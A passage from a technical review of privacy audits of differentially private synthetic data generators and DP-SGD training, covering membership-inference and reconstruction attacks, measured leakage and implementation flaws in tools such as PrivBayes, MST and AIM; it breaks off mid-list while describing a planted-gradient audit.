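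PrivBayes arranges the columns in a network where each column depends on a few others, for example income on school grade and school grade on age. *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the version they entered in a 2018 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They score how strongly each pair of columns is related, add noise to the scores, and build the network from the noisy scores alone. They then add noise to the counts for each column together with the columns it depends on. To generate a record, they sample one column at a time, first an age, then a grade given that age, then an income given that grade. The code must also avoid using the exact number of rows. If the noisy counts for 100 people sum to 93, it has to divide by 93 to get proportions. Bao and colleagues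 use Gaussian noise and an add/remove budget. The original PrivBayes, like the two implementations that Annamalai and colleagues audited, uses Laplace noise and a replacement budget.

An early version of MST won the final round of the same competition. MST first measures each column separately and drops values whose noisy counts fail a threshold test, a step called domain compression. It then picks pairs of columns that link all the columns in a tree, and measures those pairs. The contest version picked its marginals using public census records from Colorado, while the general version uses part of its privacy budget to pick them with the exponential mechanism. This mechanism scores every candidate and draws one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the score. The smaller the budget for this step, the closer the draw is to uniform.

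AIM first measures the single columns and fits a distribution to them. In each later round, it uses the exponential mechanism to select a marginal that the current fit reproduces badly, with extra weight on marginals that matter for the analyses the user has listed. It then measures that marginal with Gaussian noise and fits again. If the new measurement barely changes the fit, the following rounds use half as much noise and select marginals less randomly. AIM stops when the budget runs out, so the number of rounds and the budget used in each round depend on the data. By default, 90% of the budget goes to measurements and 10% to selection.

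DPWGAN trains two neural networks against each other instead of measuring marginals. A generator produces artificial records, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator receives the real data. At every step, the training code computes a gradient for each real record in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. The generator learns only from the discriminator's outputs, so its training counts as post-processing. A privacy accountant, the part of the code that adds up the privacy loss from each step, stops the training when the budget runs out.

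### The design of the 2024 audit

Annamalai and colleagues audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. For MST and DPWGAN, they took the original competition code, which had passed a human review. McKenna and colleagues recall that experts unknown to the competitors checked the source code and written privacy proof of every final entry. For PrivBayes, the auditors used the popular version in the DataSynthesizer library. They also audited a later rewrite of each generator that had no such review, using PrivBayes from the company Hazy, MST from the SmartNoise library and DPWGAN from the Synthcity library.

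The real data came from Adult, a US census extract cut to 11 columns, and from a log of San Francisco fire department calls cut to 10. The auditors chose a target by shortlisting the 100 records that looked most vulnerable, running a small attack 64 times on each, and keeping the record with the highest AUC. They then fitted 10,000 generators for each experiment, using 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to set its threshold and 2,000 to count its errors. They rotated these roles five times to see how much the result varied.

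They tried two release-only attacks. The simpler one scores the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record. In the query-based attack, the auditor generates thousands of synthetic datasets from data with and without the target, runs counting queries about the target's values on each one, and trains a classifier on the results.

The white-box attacks differ by generator. For MST, the attacker subtracts the exact counts of the dataset that includes the target from the noisy counts inside the fitted model. If the target was in the data, the differences are noise around zero. If not, the differences tend towards minus one in the cells that the target would have occupied. For PrivBayes, the attacker runs a classifier directly on the model's parameters. For DPWGAN, the attacker uses the discriminator's confidence that the target is real. An active attacker replaces the target's gradient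 with an artificial one that is zero in all but one position, then adds up how far the weights move in that direction over the whole training run.

The auditors ran the two release-only attacks on ordinary datasets of 1,000 records, and the query-based attack, the white-box attacks and the active attack on tiny artificial ones. An empty base dataset would be the most revealing, but none of the six programs could generate data from an empty table. Strictly speaking, this is already a violation of differential privacy, since a crash distinguishes an empty table from a table with one row. To look for other flaws, the auditors used a base of two records (four for Synthcity's DPWGAN). They also tried cutting the table to three columns, and adding a second copy of the target so that one neighbouring dataset contained it once and the other twice. In these tests they fixed the PrivBayes network and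 the MST marginals in advance, so that only the noisy measurements varied between runs.

### Measured leakage at ε = 4

The table gives the empirical ε for the worst-case datasets at a stated ε of 4. It omits Synthcity's DPWGAN, in which a programming error had removed all randomness.

| Implementation | Release-only attacker | White-box attacker | Active white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | 4.35 | 4.62 | – |
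| PrivBayes, Hazy | 2.64 | 3.23 | – |
| MST, NIST entry | 0.00 | 2.06 | – |
| MST, SmartNoise | 0.00 | 3.10 | – |
| DPWGAN, NIST entry | 0.00 | far below 4 | 3.02 |

Annamalai and colleagues also give slightly different figures for three of these cells (3.35 for Hazy's PrivBayes, 3.22 for SmartNoise's MST and 2.88 for DPWGAN), but the pattern is the same. With access to the fitted model, the auditors could demonstrate most of the stated budget for PrivBayes and for one version of MST. For DPWGAN, that access was not enough, and they had to plant gradients during training. The planted gradients gave 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31 at stated budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 10, so the audit was loosest at the smallest budget.

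The worst-case dataset differed between programs. Adding a second copy of the target raised the release-only result for Hazy's PrivBayes from 1.38 to 2.64, but the result for DataSynthesizer's version of the same algorithm stayed at about 4.35. The auditors suspect that each program's extra steps, such as validation and pre-processing, change how much it leaks. Auditors of a new implementation therefore have to search for its worst case rather than reuse the dataset from an earlier audit.

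Annamalai and colleagues call their best results "nearly tight", which is generous. They measured an epsilon of 3.10 against a stated 4, so the audit could miss an error that raises the true epsilon by a quarter. For the NIST version of MST they measured 2.06, so the true epsilon could be almost double the stated one without the measured value reaching 4. The MST audit was also looser at smaller budgets. Annamalai and colleagues attribute this to domain compression, which discards more of the data when the noise is heavier, but they did not switch it off to check.

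### Violations and their causes

The most common flaw was in how generators learned which values each column can take. The four implementations that had not come through the NIST competition read this list from the sensitive table without charging the privacy budget. Suppose the target is the only person in the data born in a certain country. That country is on the list only if the target is in the data, and the generator can only produce values on the list, so a single synthetic record with that country shows that the target is in the data. Competitors at NIST had received the lists in a public file, so their code did not need to read them from the data.

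Of the 24 experiments, 16 tested flawed programs (four programs, two datasets and budgets of ε = 1 and ε = 4). The auditors found violations in all 16 with the query-based attack on ordinary datasets, but in only 7 with the distance to the closest record. In the other nine, the distance score had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance, while the query-based attack had an AUC of at least 0.95 on the same generators. The distance score depends on the generator copying a whole record, so it can stay the same when a generator reveals one rare value in one column. Many companies and software libraries nevertheless use this distance as their privacy check, and Annamalai and colleagues advise against it.

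Researchers reported the metadata flaw in DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes in 2022, and it was still there two years later. The tiny datasets removed its effect by design, because both neighbouring datasets contained the same values. Testing on them then revealed three more flaws.

DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes exceeded its privacy budget, with an empirical ε of 4.62 against a stated 4. The release-only attack had given 4.35, but its results varied too much between repetitions to be conclusive. Annamalai and colleagues say the most likely cause is pre-processing steps that read the data but are not included in the privacy calculation, though they did not isolate the step responsible.

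Synthcity's DPWGAN reused a random seed, the starting number from which a program derives its "random" values. Fixing the seed makes results reproducible, but it also makes the privacy noise identical in every run. Anyone who knows the code can then recompute the noise, so the differential privacy guarantee no longer holds. The library's example code did not warn users about this risk.

The competition version of DPWGAN had a subtler error in its early stopping. The code switches between two privacy accountants, and for ε below 0.7 it uses one that depends on the exact number of records. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the number of training steps. The auditors found this only after trying unusual settings. With a batch size of 1, the release-only attack gave an empirical ε of 35.8 at a stated ε of 0.1 and 34.9 at a stated ε of 0.4. It found no violation at a stated ε of 1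 or 4.

These figures reflect an almost flawless attack, but their exact size means little. This is because the Gaussian conversion gives an ε of about 36 for any perfect attack on 2,000 test runs at δ = 0.00001, and a leak through the number of training steps is not Gaussian. Direct conversion would give an ε of at most 5.6, which still refutes a claim of ε = 0.1.

The stronger white-box and active attacks missed this error because both monitored the discriminator, while the extra training steps mainly affected the generator. In principle, a white-box attacker can do everything a release-only attacker can, but an actual attack uses only the signals its designer chose. An audit that runs only the most privileged attack can therefore overlook a flaw that is visible in the published data.

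Annamalai and colleagues also tested their method on an error previously found by reading the code. Version 0.1.4 of DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes added too little noise, so the true epsilon was about twice the stated one. The white-box audit gave 2.03 at a stated 1 and 3.92 at a stated 2, which matches the size of the error. Only a nearly tight audit can catch this kind of mistake. With 2,000 test runs, the audit cannot establish an epsilon above 5.6, so it detected the violation at a stated 4 but could not measure all of it, and it detected nothing at a stated 10.

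Five of the six implementations violated their guarantees in at least one setting, and one of the five had passed the expert review. The audits found no violation in the competition version of MST, but other researchers had already used a different method to find floating-point errors in MST code. The auditors reported their findings to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy had added a warning for users whose column lists came from the data. Synthcity's developers had replied, but their latest version still contained both flaws, and the other three programs had not changed.

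### MST and AIM at ε = 1

In 2024, the query-based attack measured zero leakage from MST even on the worst datasets, and earlier audits had found no leakage from correct code at ε = 1. Ganev and colleagues re-examined MST in April 2026 with a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.01.

One of their two neighbouring datasets contains ten identical records with the value 0 in all three columns. The other contains the same ten records plus one with the value 1 in all three. They fitted 5,000 generators to each dataset, had every generator release 50 synthetic records, and gave the attacker those records and the noisy counts inside the model. They trained a classifier on 4,000 of the runs, set the threshold on another 2,000 and measured errors on the remaining 4,000.

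In the main experiment, the generators measured only the three single columns, and domain compression was off. MST and AIM are identical under these settings, and both add Gaussian noise to three small tables of counts. If the tables share the budget equally, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 4. The attacker has to decide whether three noisy counts centre on zero or on one, and with that much noise even the best possible decision rule is often wrong.

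The generators' accounting implies μ = 0.45 for this budget, and the audit established a Bayesian lower bound of μ = 0.43 with 90% probability. The corresponding attack AUCs are 0.625 for the limit and 0.62 for the audit. Under a strict budget, even full leakage produces a fairly low AUC, so 0.62 on its own could be mistaken for a safety margin.

The match is close enough for the audit to detect fairly small errors. If a programmer had set the noise 10% too low, the true μ would have been 0.50, and an equally efficient attack would have returned about 0.48, above the implied 0.45.

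The gap is wider when measured against the stated ε. At δ = 0.01, μ = 0.43 corresponds to an ε of about 0.75, a quarter below the stated 1. Most of that gap arises because MST and AIM cautiously convert the requested budget into zero-concentrated differential privacy, an intermediate unit that is easy to add up over many steps. Converting (1, 0.01) directly gives μ = 0.53, so the programs add about 18% more noise than their stated budget requires. Their users get a stronger guarantee than they requested, roughly ε = 0.8, but lose accuracy.

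Ganev and colleagues attribute the earlier zeros to how auditors picked the threshold. A common method is to choose the threshold with the highest estimated μ on the validation runs, which favours extreme thresholds, where the estimate rests on a few events. Suppose the true μ is 0.45 and a very low threshold flags all 1,000 members in the validation runs and 997 of the 1,000 non-members. Because it misses no members, the estimated μ is infinite, and the method selects this threshold. On 2,000 fresh runs per side, the attack might miss one member and correctly clear six non-members. After the allowance for chance, those counts are compatible with pure guessing, so the audit's result is zero. Ganev and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, which lies in the middle of the range, where both kinds of error are common.

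They changed one component of their audit at a time, and choosing the threshold that maximised the estimated μ brought the bound down to zero, so a bad threshold is enough to hide real leakage. It may not fully explain the zeros of 2024, because those audits also used different datasets and code and kept domain compression on. A further experiment weakens the older conclusion that release-only attacks have little power against MST. When pairs of columns were measured, an attacker who saw only the synthetic records also reached μ = 0.43. On a table of three columns, 50 synthetic records evidently reveal almost as much as the noisy counts.

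### What fixed marginals and a large delta leave out

Ganev and colleagues also let the generators measure combinations of two and three columns, and with three-column tables the result rose to 0.44. But they always fixed the choice of marginals in advance, so the audit never ran the exponential mechanism, which MST and AIM use to choose what to measure based on the data. The audit would therefore have missed errors in the scores that guide this choice, in how AIM adjusts its per-round privacy budget, in domain compression, or in the code that prepares a real table with dozens of columns, long lists of categories and missing values. It confirmed only the noise on the counts and the processing after it, in one library (dpmm), which has no known violations.

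The budget is also more lenient than ε = 1 suggests, because a δ of 0.01 would permit a program to publish its entire input in one run out of a hundred. The NIST competition set δ at about 2 × 10⁻¹². With δ at 0.00001, the audited μ of 0.45 corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. A generator that satisfied ε = 1 at that δ would have a μ of at most 0.27, and its weaker signal would be harder to tell from chance with the same number of runs.

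The Gaussian conversion infers rare failures from common errors, which works only if the program behaves like Gaussian noise far into the tails. Floating-point rounding is one reason it might not. The final test consisted of 4,000 runs, so a program that exposed its data in one run out of 100,000 would very probably have passed.

### Auditing AIM with its selection step

The obstacle to auditing the whole of AIM was mathematical. Its privacy cost combines Gaussian measurements with draws from the exponential mechanism, and the available accounting did not describe the total with a Gaussian curve. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, published in October, removed it by proving how much Gaussian differential privacy a draw from the exponential mechanism provides. For a draw with a pure budget of ν, the parameter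 is

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^(ν/2) + 1))

For the exponential mechanism, the conversion from ν to μ is the same as for any algorithm with a pure budget, but with ν/2 in place of ν. This tighter conversion holds because the mechanism has a property called bounded range. For any two neighbouring datasets, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities varies by at most ν across outcomes. For a general algorithm with the same budget, this log-ratio could run from −ν to +ν, a range twice as wide. At ν = 1, the general conversion gives μ = 1.23 and the exponential mechanism's gives μ = 0.62.

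Squared values of μ add up, even when the number of steps and the budget for each depend on earlier results. AIM-GDP, a variant of AIM by Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, keeps a running total. Each measurement adds 1/σ², each selection adds the square of the μ above, and the algorithm stops when the total reaches the square of the target μ. It is otherwise the same as AIM. Its tighter accounting lets it add less noise, and the error in its marginals was 3% lower on average over four datasets and four budgets.

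The whole program now has a single μ, so the auditors could leave the selection switched on. They used the same pair of tiny datasets and again fitted 10,000 generators. They demonstrated μ = 0.50 against a theoretical 0.53, the value converted directly from (ε, δ) = (1, 0.01). This corresponds to an ε of about 0.92 against the theoretical 1, and it is the first tight audit of AIM that includes its data-dependent selection.

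The audit is a weak test of the selection step. At least 90% of the squared budget goes to Gaussian measurements, so an attacker who learned nothing from the choice of marginals could still reach √0.9 × 0.53, or 0.50, which is the measured value. The audit shows that the complete program, including selection, does not visibly exceed its budget on these data. It does not show that selection leaks its full share of the budget, and it could miss a moderate error there. If selection used twice its intended μ, for example, the true total would be about 0.60, but only an attack that exploited the choice of marginals would detect the difference. A three-column table also has only seven possible marginals, so AIM has little to choose from. A dataset designed to make the choice itself revealing would be a stronger test.

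Ganev and colleagues also address the flaw that had affected four of the six programs in 2024. Their longer pipeline uses 10% of the privacy budget to prepare the columns before AIM-GDP starts. It counts how often each category occurs, adds Gaussian noise, keeps the categories whose noisy count passes a threshold, and merges the rest into a single "other" group. A value that only one person has will almost never appear on the resulting list. The published audit covers only AIM-GDP, on columns whose values are known in advance. The privacy of the preparation step is supported only by a proof, and nobody has yet tested its code with an attack of this kind.

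### From worst-case data to ordinary records

A tight result on a dataset of ten identical records supports the accounting. The code that ran added about as much noise as the proof requires, and the proof does not greatly overstate the leakage. If the guarantee of μ = 0.45 is correct, no attacker can achieve an AUC above 0.625 against any person in any table.

The risk to an ordinary person can be much lower than the worst-case figure. In the audits, the attacker knows every other record, so only the privacy noise obscures whether one more person is present. Someone who attacks a real table of a town's residents rarely knows how many of them share the target's age group and occupation. If the attacker's best guess is 200, give or take 20, one extra person changes the count too little to stand out from that uncertainty, even without privacy noise. The worst-case figure is more realistic for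 a person with a rare combination of values, because few other residents, if any, share it.

The 2024 audit offers little evidence on the size of this difference. On natural datasets of 1,000 records, Annamalai and colleagues measured an empirical ε of about zero for the competition versions of MST and DPWGAN. They used a query-based attack that also returned zero on the worst-case datasets, where a white-box attack demonstrated an ε of 2.06 for the same MST program. The query-based attack's failure on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the people in such tables are safe.

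## Attacks on released tabular data with ordinary records

Most published tests of synthetic tables use people from real datasets and give the attacker only the released records. They are closer than worst-case audits to what an outsider could do, but their low scores are harder to interpret.

### Shadow modelling and targeted queries

Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso published an influential early study of this kind in 2022. Their membership attack trains reference models with and without the target, a method also called shadow modelling. The classifier that compares the models' outputs needs a fixed-length list of numbers, so they summarised each synthetic table by its basic statistics, histograms and correlations. They also trained models on synthetic records to predict a withheld attribute of a real person. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, report that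 the study concluded that synthetic data rarely provides strong anonymisation.

One person barely changes these summaries, because they describe the whole table. *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an open-source toolbox of attacks, replaces them with counting queries about the target. Each query picks a random set of columns and measures the share of synthetic records that match the target on all of them. For a 93-year-old widower in Leeds, one query might count 93-year-old widowers and another widowers in Leeds. A generator that preserves such counts also preserves the target's effect on them.

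Houssiau and colleagues tested this attack on MST with ε = 10, using records from the 2011 census of England and Wales. The attacker knew 499 of the 500 input records and had to decide which of two people's records was the last one. The targeted queries reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.63 for the attack by Stadler and colleagues. To avoid selection bias, Houssiau and colleagues chose the attack and threshold on a tenth of the test outputs and calculated the empirical epsilon on the rest. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.86 to 1.39, far below 10.

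They suggest that the privacy proof may be loose, that randomly chosen records may leak less than worst-case ones, or that a better attack may exist. The conversion to epsilon also explains part of the gap. If MST's output behaves like Gaussian noise, an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.74, or an ε of about 3 at δ = 0.00001, before allowing for chance. With that many test runs, even a perfect attack could not have certified an ε much above 6. However, the test swapped one record for another, and an add/remove budget of 10 would have permitted a replacement ε of up to 20, which would widen the gap. The attacker knew every record except the last, so ignorance of the data can't explain the low result.

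### Local density and distance

Shadow modelling requires the attacker to run the same generator many times. DOMIAS, an attack that Boris van Breugel and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the synthetic data and a reference dataset of real records from the same population. The attacker estimates the density of synthetic records and of reference records around the target, then divides the first by the second. A high ratio suggests that the generator has overfitted around the target.

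Neighbour counts show why the division helps. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 synthetic records and 1,000 reference records. A 40-year-old married office worker has 60 synthetic and 58 reference records nearby, a ratio of 1.03. A 93-year-old widower has 6 and 2, a ratio of 3. DOMIAS ranks the widower as the more likely member, although the office worker has more synthetic neighbours.

An attacker who uses the distance to the closest synthetic record would rank them in the opposite order. The office worker's part of the table is so crowded that it probably contains an identical synthetic record whether or not he was in the data. Houssiau and colleagues point out that a copy of a real record is a leak only if the copy is more likely to appear when that person is in the real data. The distance does not measure this difference in likelihood, and it can also miss a rare value in a single column,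 as the audit of six implementations found.

Distance attacks work against generators that copy whole records. On Adult, the US census extract, Golob and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.77 for a distance attack on TabDDPM, a diffusion model without formal privacy. Dividing the attack's distance by the distance to the nearest real record raised the AUC to 0.80. Both attacks scored 0.50 on MST.

Many developers also use distance to score a whole dataset, by the proportion of training records that lie closer to the synthetic data than to a reference set. They often take a proportion of 0.5 as a sign of privacy. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.225 between this proportion and the AUC of the best membership attack. Two generators, TVAE and TabSyn, had the same average proportion, 0.758, but the best attacks identified 3.0% of TVAE's training records with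 no false positives and 4.3% of TabSyn's. Interpreting 0.5 as a sign of privacy also assumes that the synthetic and reference sets are the same size. In this benchmark the synthetic data was about eight times as large as the reference set, so a training record would usually lie closer to the synthetic data by chance.

### The Synth-MIA benchmark

Ward and colleagues built a library of 13 attacks that require no knowledge of the generator and ran them on nine generators and 48 public datasets. They trained each generator on 80% of a dataset and split the rest equally between a reference set for the attacker and a held-out set of non-members. They repeated this with five random seeds and recorded the best attack score on each release.

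The average best AUC ranged from 0.536 to 0.594. RealTabFormer, a language-model generator that was among the best at reproducing the data, leaked the most, and smaller training sets tended to leak more. Gen-LRA, which measures how much the synthetic data's likelihood rises when the attacker adds the target to the reference set, had the best AUC more often than any other attack, but on only 25.4% of the releases. An auditor who relies on one attack will therefore often miss leakage that another would find.

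The only differentially private generator in the benchmark was PATE-GAN, which splits the real data among several "teacher" classifiers and trains the generator using their noisy votes. At ε = 1, its average best AUC was 0.536, the lowest of the nine generators, though a normalising flow with no formal privacy guarantee scored 0.538. The results were much worse on the ten datasets where the attacks worked best.

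| PATE-GAN budget | Best AUC, ten most exposed datasets | Members caught with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.628 | 19.0% |
| ε = 5 | 0.670 | 24.8% |
| ε = 10 | 0.668 | 25.4% |

Ward and colleagues conclude that even a conservative private generator can fail. At ε = 1, the true-positive rate can be at most about 2.7 times the false-positive rate, so whether the 19% is a violation depends on how precisely the false-positive rate was measured. A dataset of 500 records leaves only 50 held-out people. Even if none of them are wrongly flagged, the underlying false-positive rate could be as high as 7.1%, which would allow a true-positive rate of up to 19.3%. With 1,000 held-out people and no false positives, the limit would be about 1%, and the same result would refute the guarantee. The averages over ten datasets don't show which case applies. PATE-GAN's code may contain an error,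 but these figures aren't enough to establish one.

The small held-out sets also weaken the claim that every generator exposes 2% to 5% of its training records perfectly. With 50 non-members, an attack that assigns random scores places about 2% of members above the highest non-member. The best of 13 such attacks would average about 6% if their scores were independent. The five seeds do not remove this error, because all five runs on a dataset used the same members and non-members, so a set of unusually ordinary non-members would affect every run.

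### Why the "effective epsilon" certifies nothing

Ward and colleagues define the effective epsilon of a release as the highest true-positive rate that any attack in a chosen set reaches at a false-positive rate below a given limit. This is a rate between 0 and 1 rather than a differential privacy epsilon, so an effective epsilon of 0.19 cannot be compared directly with a privacy budget of 1.

An epsilon computed from this rate would not be a certified lower bound, because the benchmark does not account for chance, takes the best of 13 attacks on the same records, and scores members that all come from one training run. Houssiau and colleagues avoided these problems, so their figure of 0.86 is a usable lower bound.

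The best score also doesn't give an upper limit on leakage, because a real attacker can use attacks outside the set. Ward and colleagues argue that it does give one for an attacker limited to the set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) describes LevAtt, an attack that compares records as strings of digits instead of points in a table. LevAtt identified members almost perfectly on some generators built from language models, a leak that attacks on the table's numerical features are not designed to detect.

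### Reconstruction from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1,000

An attacker can also try to recover a person's hidden values. Golob and colleagues won the 2025 round of a NIST exercise in which teams attacked de-identified and synthetic tables, then extended the test to six private generators (MST, AIM, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM and PrivateGSD) with budgets from 0.1 to 1,000. Their attacker trains a model on the synthetic data and uses it to predict the hidden columns from a few known facts about each person, such as age, sex and education.

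Their score gives more credit for guessing rare values. Always guessing a column's most common value uses no information about the individual and earns 100/C points, where C is the number of possible values, so it scores 50 on a yes-or-no column.

The budget at which attacks beat this baseline depends on the data. On 10,000 records from Adult, a random forest scored 16.0 against MST at ε = 0.1, compared with 10.3 for the baseline. On 1,000 records from a US health survey, attacks on MST clearly beat the baseline of 42.5 only at about ε = 10, where the best score was 45.6. With 100,000 records from the same survey, one attack scored 45.1 at ε = 0.1, against a baseline of 42.2. The noise is the same size whatever the size of the table, so it hides less of the overall pattern in a large one.

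Beating that baseline doesn't show that the release exposed anyone in the data, and the formal guarantee proves this for the Adult result. At ε = 0.1, replacing one person with another can change the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. If the attack scores 16.0 on people in the data, it must score at least 13.1 on people outside it, which is above the baseline of 10.3. At least 2.8 of the attack's 5.7 points of advantage therefore come from patterns in the population.

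A better baseline is the same attack on held-out people, whose records were not used to train the generator. Golob and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, with an attacker who knew everything in a person's record except whether their income was high or low. The table averages three attacks over five separate samples of the data.

| Release | Score, people in the data | Score, held-out people | Gap, with 95% interval |
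|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (deletes records with rare combinations) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 (17.6 to 22.4) |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 (10.9 to 16.1) |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 1.0 (−3.3 to 5.3) |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 (−4.5 to 6.5) |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1 | 56.5 | 54.4 | 2.1 (−0.4 to 4.5) |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1,000 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.9) |

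For the private generators, the attacks did not reliably beat this baseline at any budget tested, even ε = 1,000. At ε = 1, MST's formal guarantee would allow an attack that scores 54.7 on held-out people to score up to about 94 on members, because the test replaces one record with another, which doubles the add/remove epsilon. The measured score on members was 54.9. At ε = 10 and above, the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

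Reconstruction also improved little above ε = 10. On Adult, the average score of three attacks rose by 5.7 to 11.4 points between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, depending on the generator and the known columns. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1,000, it changed by −0.9 to +3.4 points for the five generators with results at both budgets. Golob and colleagues attribute this to the limited structure that each generator can represent. MST, for example, measures pairs of columns that form a tree, and reducing the noise does not add the relationships it leaves out. The few scores that kept rising came mostly from Naive Bayes, an attack that adds up many weak links between pairs of columns.

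### Protection in practice or weak attacks

The low scores at large budgets could mean that these generators protect people better than their proofs guarantee. An outsider doesn't know everyone else in the table, the random draw of synthetic records adds uncertainty, and a generator that publishes only a few broad counts retains little about any individual even without noise. The held-out comparison supports this reading. The same three attacks found gaps of 13 to 20 points in releases that retain real records, so they could detect memorisation.

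If this reading is right, MST's protection at ε = 10 comes mostly from its design and the data, not from the budget, and another generator with the same budget may not provide it. Golob and colleagues give the example of randomised response, the coin-flip survey technique. At ε = 10, differential privacy permits a version that reports the true answer 99.995% of the time. An attacker recovers almost every answer from that release, but gained only about one point from MST at the same budget.

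The alternative explanation is that the attacks are too weak. Detecting a copied record is easier than detecting a shift of one in a noisy count, so an attack that succeeds against TabDDPM may still miss MST's leaks. The reconstruction attacks also only use the synthetic data to train a predictor, and none exploits the generator's design. Golob and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which membership attacks on MST and PrivateGSD kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000. The distance attacks in their new study scored 0.50 on MST at both budgets tested. A generic attack can therefore remain at chance while a better one finds more leakage as the noise shrinks.

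They attribute the contrast to the difficulty of the two tasks, since membership is a single yes-or-no fact while reconstruction requires many values to fit together. This is plausible, but it means that someone whose presence in the data is itself sensitive, such as a patient in a cancer registry, cannot be reassured by a plateau in reconstruction.

Averages can also hide a small number of exposed people. At ε = 1,000, the attack on MST scored 1.3 times as high on the most unusual tenth of people as on the rest, compared with 1.0 times at ε = 1. The memorisation test had only five samples, and an average gap of 6.5 points is still within its interval for MST at ε = 1,000. Hafner and Sun note that a generator looks more private when the attacker is unsure about the other training records or the random seed. An attacker with better information may therefore do better than a low score suggests.

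The evidence favours real protection against reconstruction by an outsider, because fourteen very different attacks gave similar results and the held-out gaps are small. For membership inference, it is more convincing that the attacks did poorly because they were weak, at least for MST and PrivateGSD.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- **Compare with the best possible attack.** With the choice of marginals fixed, an auditor can calculate how well an ideal attacker would do against MST's Gaussian noise, given a stated level of uncertainty about the other records. If the release-only attack comes close to that limit, its low score reflects real protection. If it falls far short, the attack is weak.
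- **Change one condition at a time.** The auditor can keep the generator and target fixed, then give the attacker the noisy counts instead of the synthetic records, and then the other people's data. A jump at one step identifies what was protecting the target. If nothing changes even with full access, the auditor should suspect the attack.
- **Use a target that should be detectable.** At ε = 1,000 the noise almost disappears, so an attacker who has the counts and knows everyone else should recognise an added person with a rare combination of values, provided that MST measures the relevant columns. An attack that fails this test cannot support claims about smaller budgets.
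- **Test unusual people individually.** Hundreds of runs with and without the same rare person would reveal a risk that an average over 1,000 people can hide.

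## Audits of private model training

Generators such as MST protect people by adding noise to counts. Many private text generators are instead language models, neural networks that predict the next word, and their privacy budget comes from how they are trained. The standard training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Text sampled from a model trained on private documents with DP-SGD is covered by the training run's budget, because sampling is post-processing.

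### One step of DP-SGD

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, each measuring how much the model's error on a record changes when that parameter changes slightly. Ordinary training uses the gradients from a batch of records to reduce the error. DP-SGD does the same but limits how much any one record can contribute.

1. The program puts each record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
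2. It computes the gradient of each record in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size, multiplies it by a learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

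If a record were in every batch, it could shift each noisy sum by up to C against noise of σC. Each step would then have a Gaussian privacy parameter of μ = 1/σ, and T steps would have √T/σ. Random sampling lowers this total because the record is missing from most batches and an attacker does not know which ones. For a long run with a small q, the total is approximately

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

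Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, trained an image classifier with T = 2,500, q = 8.19% and σ = 2.62. Without sampling, μ would be 19, which gives almost no protection. With sampling it is about 1.62, or an ε of about 7.7 at δ = 0.00001, close to the 8 they state for the run. Accounting software computes the total more exactly. Nasr and colleagues note that adding up the ε of every step instead gives values above 10,000 for accurate networks. The estimate with sampling assumes that the program samples records as in step 1, but many programs shuffle the data into fixed batches.

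### Planted gradients

Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea published an early audit of DP-SGD in 2020. They planted poisoned records in the training data, trained many models with and without them, and tested whether an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart. One of their designs, ClipBKD, places the poisoned record along the direction in which the real data varies least, so that few other records obscure it.

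Researchers suspected at the time that the proof for DP-SGD greatly overstated the leakage. In 2021, Milad Nasr and co-authors partly refuted this by giving the attacker every power that the proof allows. Their measured ε came close to the proved one, but only when the training data was empty apart from the target record, and only after thousands of training runs. The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues reached similar results on ordinary datasets. The attack, in the form that later audits use, works like this:

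1. The attacker picks one of the model's parameters and builds an artificial gradient with the value C in that position and zeros everywhere else. Its length is exactly C, so clipping does not change it.
2. In runs that include the target, the program adds this gradient to the sum whenever the target enters the batch.
3. After each step, the attacker reads the noisy sum at the chosen position.
4. The attacker totals the readings from all steps and guesses "member" if the total passes a threshold.

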